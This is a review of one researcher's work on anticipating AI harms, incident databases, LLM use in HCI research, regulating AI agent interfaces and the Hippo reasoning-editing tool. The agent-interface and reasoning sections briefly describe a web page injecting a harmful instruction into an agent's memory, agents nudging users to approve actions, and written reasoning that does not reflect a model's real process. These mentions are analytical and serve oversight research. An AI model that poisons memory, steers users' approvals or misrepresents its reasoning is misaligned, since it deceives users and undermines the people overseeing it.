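The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Still, their study gives a good reason not to treat the number of cards about a harm as a measure of how common or serious it is. The press in every country studied paid little attention to people relying too heavily on AI or losing control over their own decisions, so a catalogue built from news would make those risks look minor.

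### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which helped train BLIP's title filter, covers only AI and records individual events. In November 2026, for example, it recorded an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall during a trial in the Japanese city of Toyooka, with no injuries. Anyone can submit a report, and editors index it. BLIP's cards, by contrast, tend to describe a general effect, such as the nausea some people feel when they use virtual reality, and they include technologies unrelated to AI.

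An event is easier to verify and count, but harms that build up slowly, such as changes in beauty standards, may never produce a single incident to report. Pang and colleagues preferred automatic collection because the AI Incident Database relied on volunteers to find and enter cases. The volunteers have kept adding them, however. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, and by mid-November 2026 the numbering had passed 1,800. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 additions between May and July.

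The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that processes news automatically, as BLIP does. The monitor listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Automatic collection produces a longer list, though the two projects do not count the same things.

BLIP was designed to check for new articles every week, which requires someone to maintain the site and pay for the language model. Pang lists the 2024 paper on his homepage, *About Me*, but does not say whether BLIP's site is still active.

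### Asking a model directly

Pang and colleagues built a catalogue rather than have researchers describe a project to a language model and ask what might go wrong, because earlier attempts at that had produced generic answers and because models can invent facts. BLIP's summaries can also be wrong, but each links to an article the user can check. The team did not compare BLIP with direct prompting, and the objection about generic answers is weaker now that models are much more capable.

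*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), presented at the same CHI conference, describes a tool that combines both approaches. It works inside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. From those instructions, it finds related news articles in the AI Incident Database and generates possible uses of the resulting application, the people each use could affect, and how it might harm them. Users can edit the generated items or add their own.

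Farsight's user test was stronger than BLIP's in one important respect, because it checked whether people could anticipate more harms without the tool after using it. First, 42 people at a large technology company listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They were then randomly assigned to use Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a document containing existing guidance on harms. Afterwards, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. The document made almost no difference. The improvement shows that people who used either version of Farsight had learned something, though the test measured this only a few minutes later.

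Raters who did not know which tool each person had used judged the extra harms no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, so this is weak evidence about quality. Still, it fits the worry that treating harm as a brainstorming exercise can make people better at producing possibilities without making them better at finding the important ones. Some of Farsight's own suggestions were far-fetched, such as scammers using a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. One participant said that learning about so many possible misuses, with no way to prevent them, added to their anxiety.

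Participants rated Farsight's panel of past incidents lower than its other features. Some found the articles irrelevant to their application, and others did not want to spend time reading them. This challenges BLIP's premise that people need real cases. BLIP's short summaries address the complaint about reading time, but relevance is harder to address. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) proposes linking past incidents to present uses of AI where people can still act on the risk.

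Other recent tools also start from the user's own plans. *Usage Governance Advisor*, by Daly, Tirupathi and colleagues, describes an IBM system that takes an organisation's plain-language account of how it intends to use AI and helps the organisation decide which risks to evaluate. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents an AI assistant for researchers and students in the social sciences and humanities, but it focuses on research ethics, which is closer to an IRB's work than to forecasting a technology's effects on society.

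## Studies of language models and AI agents

After using a language model to build BLIP, Pang began studying the models themselves. He is first author of a review of how HCI researchers use them and of a user study about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He also shares first authorship of two short papers on AI governance and is one of several co-authors on a paper about AI-built websites and on two open AI systems.

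### How HCI researchers use language models

In *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), Pang, Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 153 papers from the CHI conferences of 2020 to 2024. They found 152 of these by searching the titles and abstracts of 4,077 papers for terms such as "language model" and "ChatGPT". To check the search, Pang read 200 of the rejected papers and found one more, which mentioned GPT-4 once, in its methods.

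One miss in 200 would mean about 20 among all the rejected papers, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single case. The review probably undercounts the use of models as research tools, because researchers who use a model to sort their data may mention it only in passing, while those who build a chatbot usually say so in the abstract.

Three researchers developed a list of categories over four rounds. In each round they separately labelled ten randomly chosen papers, then discussed their disagreements. They divided the remaining papers among themselves. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.77 for the roles models played to 0.89 for limitations and risks.

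| Role of the language model | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a system | 96 | A chatbot for people with early-stage dementia |
| Subject of users' opinions | 36 | How LGBTQ+ people experience chatbots as mental health support |
| Object of study | 15 | Errors in ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions |
| Research tool | 15 | Labelling posts from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours |
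| Stand-in for participants or users | 11 | Simulated readers who give a writer feedback |

In some papers, the model had more than one role. In 61% of the sampled papers, the contributions included a system the researchers had built or designed, compared with 24.5% in an earlier count of CHI papers in general. Pang and colleagues suggest that language models have made prototypes easier to build. If so, researchers also have less time between having an idea and releasing something people can use, so it is more important to think about harm early.

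The most obvious threat to a study's validity is using a model to do the researcher's work or to replace participants. All 15 papers that used models as research tools gave reasons for the choice, and 14 tested how well the model did the task. Ten of the 11 papers with simulated people did both. But Pang and colleagues warn that checking a model against real people may take more effort than the model saves.

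Reproducibility was a bigger problem. About 85% of the papers used or studied OpenAI's GPT models, whose training data is secret and whose behaviour can change without notice. Of the 146 papers that involved prompting a model, 59 did not publish the prompts, so others cannot repeat those studies properly. Some authors replied to doubts about their model by saying a better one could replace it later. Pang and colleagues object that this may leave the model's developer responsible for whether the study's conclusions hold. About one paper in six warned of errors or biases without saying what they were.

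Authors discussed weaknesses in their studies much more often than harm to society. The reviewers found that authors raised concerns about the validity of their research in 139 papers, most often about who took part and in what setting, but mentioned possible harmful consequences in only 35. Seventeen papers mentioned economic harm, such as lost jobs, and one mentioned environmental harm. While 145 papers had a limitations section, only 22 had an ethics or impact statement.

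This fits earlier interviews in which computer scientists told Pang's team that they tended to consider consequences when a form required it. A limitations section is customary at CHI, but the conference had no standard requirement for an ethics statement. The figure of 35 may be somewhat low, because the reviewers relied mainly on the limitations sections and could have missed harms that authors discussed elsewhere. Authors may also have considered harms without writing about them.

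Pang and colleagues end their review with questions for researchers to ask throughout a project. For example, someone planning a system should ask whether a mock-up secretly operated by a person would answer the research question just as well. The questions are meant as "prompts for reflection, not a checklist for completion", although some interviewees had wanted a checklist. Pang and colleagues did not test whether the questions improve research. On the review's website, they invite others to suggest missing papers and say they want to extend the analysis beyond CHI.

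### What "sociotechnical" adds to AI governance

In April 2025, Pang and Kevin Feng, another doctoral student at the University of Washington, led a one-day workshop on AI governance at CHI in Yokohama. AI governance covers how governments, companies and other organisations make and enforce decisions about AI. Much of the technical research on it deals with data, algorithms and computing power.

In *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, their proposal for the workshop, Feng, Pang and colleagues argue that this is not enough. A "sociotechnical" approach treats the technology and the people around it as one system, which includes people's working habits, culture and who has power over whom. Suppose a company requires an employee to approve every payment an AI agent makes. A technical test can show whether the agent waits for approval, but not whether an employee with hundreds of requests a day reads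 them or feels free to refuse one.

The organisers asked for work on four problems: anticipating the most important risks, deciding who should deal with them, designing tools to do so, and evaluating whether the tools work. The first problem continues Pang's earlier research but also involves ranking risks. BLIP's user tests measured how many harms people could list, but a regulator with limited staff has to know which ones to address first.

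The term's breadth is also a weakness, since almost any study of people and AI could qualify. *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, one of the workshop papers, by Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), is about where researchers who take this approach agree and differ. The proposal is more useful as a list of questions than as a method. Feng and colleagues planned to turn the discussions into a public collection of research questions and resources.

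### Regulating what users of AI agents see

Pang and Feng took up the third problem, designing tools, in a paper to which they and Tae Soo Kim of KAIST, a South Korean university, contributed equally. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), written for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, proposes that governments regulate the screens and controls through which people use AI agents.

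Governments already regulate the interfaces of other software. Marketing emails must let recipients unsubscribe, and accessibility laws require that people with visual or motor impairments can use an interface. Such rules also affect the underlying system, because if the law required a working stop button, the developer would have to build an agent that can stop.

The team examined 22 agent systems, including research prototypes and commercial products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Each system worked in several steps, could take actions or use other software, and was either publicly available or documented in detail. Three of the researchers collected screenshots, grouped similar features and identified six design patterns.

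| Design pattern | What it gives the user | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A record of each step | The displayed reasoning may not match the real process |
| Transfer of control | A way to stop the agent or take over | The agent may be halfway through an action |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, where the agent also collects less information | The user may stop paying attention |
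| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it must ask permission | The rules may be ambiguous, or the agent may nudge the user to approve |
| Editable memory | A way to see, correct and delete what the agent has stored | The developer may hide the controls in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | Confirmation that the agent is working in an isolated environment, and that the isolation still holds | A poor measure may give false reassurance |

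Editable memory is an example of what such a rule could achieve. Agents often store facts and preferences they have inferred about their users. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to order glucose tablets for a visiting relative. The agent wrongly records that the user has diabetes and leaves sweet foods out of grocery orders for months. With an editable memory, the user could find and delete the entry. Feng and colleagues also want regulators to require that the controls be within a few clicks, so that developers can't comply while hiding them.

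This would help people correct mistakes and remove private information they don't want the agent to use. It would also reduce what the researchers call an information asymmetry, in which the agent has information that its user does not.

However, deleting an entry from a list does not necessarily delete the information. The company may still have the original conversation, and the agent could read it again and draw the same conclusion. The agent may also have passed the information to a shop or another agent. If the list shows only a summary of what the system stores, the user cannot correct the rest. A rule about the interface would therefore need a rule about deletion as well, and someone would have to test both. An evaluator could tell the agent a false preference, delete it through the interface and check whether the agent still acts on it.

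Editable memory is also a weak defence against attacks. A malicious web page might trick an agent into storing a harmful instruction. The user could remove the instruction only after noticing it, and by then the agent might already have followed it.

The paper makes three policy recommendations. Regulators should start with features that developers have little reason to provide voluntarily. They should learn from laws against "dark patterns" (designs that steer people into choices that benefit the company) and test new rules on users to see whether the rules backfire. They should also work with organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR, to check that the required features work.

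The first recommendation is sensible, but a government that followed it would begin with the feature that is hardest to specify. Feng and colleagues' main example is the condition of an agent's sandbox, which few products report, and they admit that they don't know which measures of it are best. Their survey of products is good evidence that developers can build most of these features, but it does not show that the features protect anyone, because the researchers did not test them with users.

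### Hippo and the reasoning of language models

Pang had already tested a version of the first pattern, visible thoughts. Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a system that lets people change this text before the model uses it. Pang posted the paper in June 2025, and it was on the programme of the ACM Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces in March 2026.

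Hippo uses GPT-4o to divide the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, into a branching tree of topics. If someone asks where to travel for spring break, one branch might cover beaches and another the cost. When the reasoning contains an uncertain assumption, such as a small budget, Hippo pauses and asks the user about it. Users can also add, edit, delete or regenerate any part of the tree. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning, and Hippo highlights the parts of the tree that resemble each sentence of the answer.

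Sixteen people, aged 19 to 40, tried both Hippo and a simpler system. The simpler one displayed the reasoning as ordinary text that they could also edit, which made it a fairer comparison than a chatbot with no editing. One dilemma was whether to intervene in the finances of parents with cognitive decline, and the other was whether to confront a friend who keeps eating the participant's food. The researchers varied which system and dilemma came first. After using each system, participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7.

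| Average rating | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout made the logic clear | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Aware of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confident about the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Gained useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
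| Satisfied with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Cautious when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Hippo clearly made people feel more in control and better able to follow the reasoning. The result for confidence is much weaker, because testing nine statements makes it more likely that one p-value will fall just below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. With a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for this problem, only the first two results in the table would remain significant.

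The comparison also can't show which part of Hippo helped, because the simpler system lacked both the tree and the questions. The questions may have mattered more. Participants rarely changed the reasoning except in response to Hippo's questions. With the plain text, only four participants added their own experiences or opinions, and one said, "I don't know where to start." Plain text with a few well-placed questions might have done almost as well as Hippo.

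All nine ratings are also participants' opinions. Pang and colleagues did not check whether participants could name the assumptions they felt aware of, or whether anyone made a better decision. Higher confidence could be harmful if the answer is no better. Seven participants said Hippo made them more cautious about the final answer, while another seven said it made them less cautious.

Some participants did not want to be involved. Eleven of the 16 said they rarely or never read the reasoning that existing models display, which is a problem for any policy that relies on users to inspect what an agent does. One participant thought a model that asked for so much confirmation could not be very good. After the study, a neuroscientist used Hippo to ask how the brain consolidates memories. Hippo stopped to ask about a mechanism that the model was "a bit fuzzy" on, but the neuroscientist did not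 feel like giving input there.

### Does the displayed reasoning explain the answer?

A more basic objection is that a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, citing *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others. A person could correct every assumption in Hippo's tree and still miss the one that determined the answer.

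They reply that they claim only that participants saw their input in the answers and found this useful, not that users' feedback made the reasoning or the answers more accurate or personal. They also say that Hippo's highlighting matches passages with similar meanings and does not show that one passage caused the other.

The reply is more convincing for steering a model than for understanding it. Edited reasoning goes back into the model before it answers, so it can affect the result even if the original text was misleading. One participant told Hippo that the friend in the dilemma tended to "gaslight", and the answer included advice on what to do if that happened. But an ordinary follow-up message might have had the same effect, and the researchers did not test this. Deleting a passage also does not guarantee that the model will ignore the idea. It is even more doubtful that participants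 became more aware of the model's assumptions, since they could see only the ones it had written down.

In the agent-interface paper, Feng and colleagues also say that the benefits of showing an agent's thoughts depend on whether those thoughts faithfully reflect its reasoning. A regulator could more safely require a record of the agent's actions, such as the pages it opened and the messages it sent, because other software can verify them.

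### Will AI make websites look the same?

Pang also co-authored *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether "vibe coding" could make websites more alike. Vibe coding means creating software by describing it to an AI model instead of writing the code. Donghoon Shin led the work during an internship at Microsoft Research.

The team reviewed 13 academic papers and 50 other sources, such as blog posts and forum discussions. Shin also spent a week building websites with six tools, including ChatGPT Canvas and Lovable. The researchers then adapted existing lists of AI harms and sorted the risks into seven types, including stereotyped designs and code that its owner cannot maintain.

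They argue that these problems reinforce one another. A person who asks for a website without specifying its appearance leaves most design choices to the model, which tends to use styles common in its training data. If the result looks professional and is hard to change, the person will probably keep it. In one example, the models gave a Japanese retail chain a minimalist website and justified this as a cultural preference, although earlier research found that Japanese websites tend to put a lot of information on the page.

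Shin and colleagues propose "productive friction", in which the tool pauses where the user ought to think. For example, someone who wants a website for a café in São Paulo would first choose among several local styles. A company's tool could point out where a new page departs from the company's usual design. Hippo's questions are similar, and its user study suggests that people answer such questions but that some find them annoying.

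The paper makes a plausible case for the risk but does not measure it. Its sources show what people say about vibe coding but not how often each problem occurs, and a week with six tools cannot establish a trend across the web. Websites were becoming more alike before generative AI, because many developers used the same ready-made components, such as those in Bootstrap. To find out whether AI makes this worse, researchers would need to compare many sites built with and without AI by similar people for similar purposes. They would also need to test whether productive friction makes designs more varied or only slows the work.

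### Contributions to open AI systems

Pang has also worked on two systems from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute separate from the Allen School. The first, OLMoTrace, lets users compare a language model's answer with the model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists Pang among the contributors to the research, but not as one of the two core contributors.

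OLMoTrace finds passages in an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models that appear word for word in the model's training data. The largest model's training data contains about 3.2 billion documents, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. If an answer includes the claim that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open documents that contain the same words and judge whether those documents are reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer, a caution that also applies to Hippo's highlighting.

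The second system, MolmoWeb, is an AI agent that uses websites. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) lists Pang fifth of 16 authors and as one of seven who made equal technical contributions, but not as a core contributor. The agent takes in a screenshot of a web page, writes a short thought, then clicks, types or scrolls. Its training data included more than 30,000 demonstrations by people.

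On WebVoyager, a test of everyday web tasks, MolmoWeb succeeded 78.2% of the time on the first attempt and 94.7% with four attempts. On the harder Online-Mind2Web, it succeeded 35.3% and 60.5% of the time. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers can't properly study the best commercial web agents because companies keep the training data and methods secret. They planned to release MolmoWeb's model, data and code. The release would address one of the main complaints in Pang's literature review, since other researchers could rerun the same version of the model.
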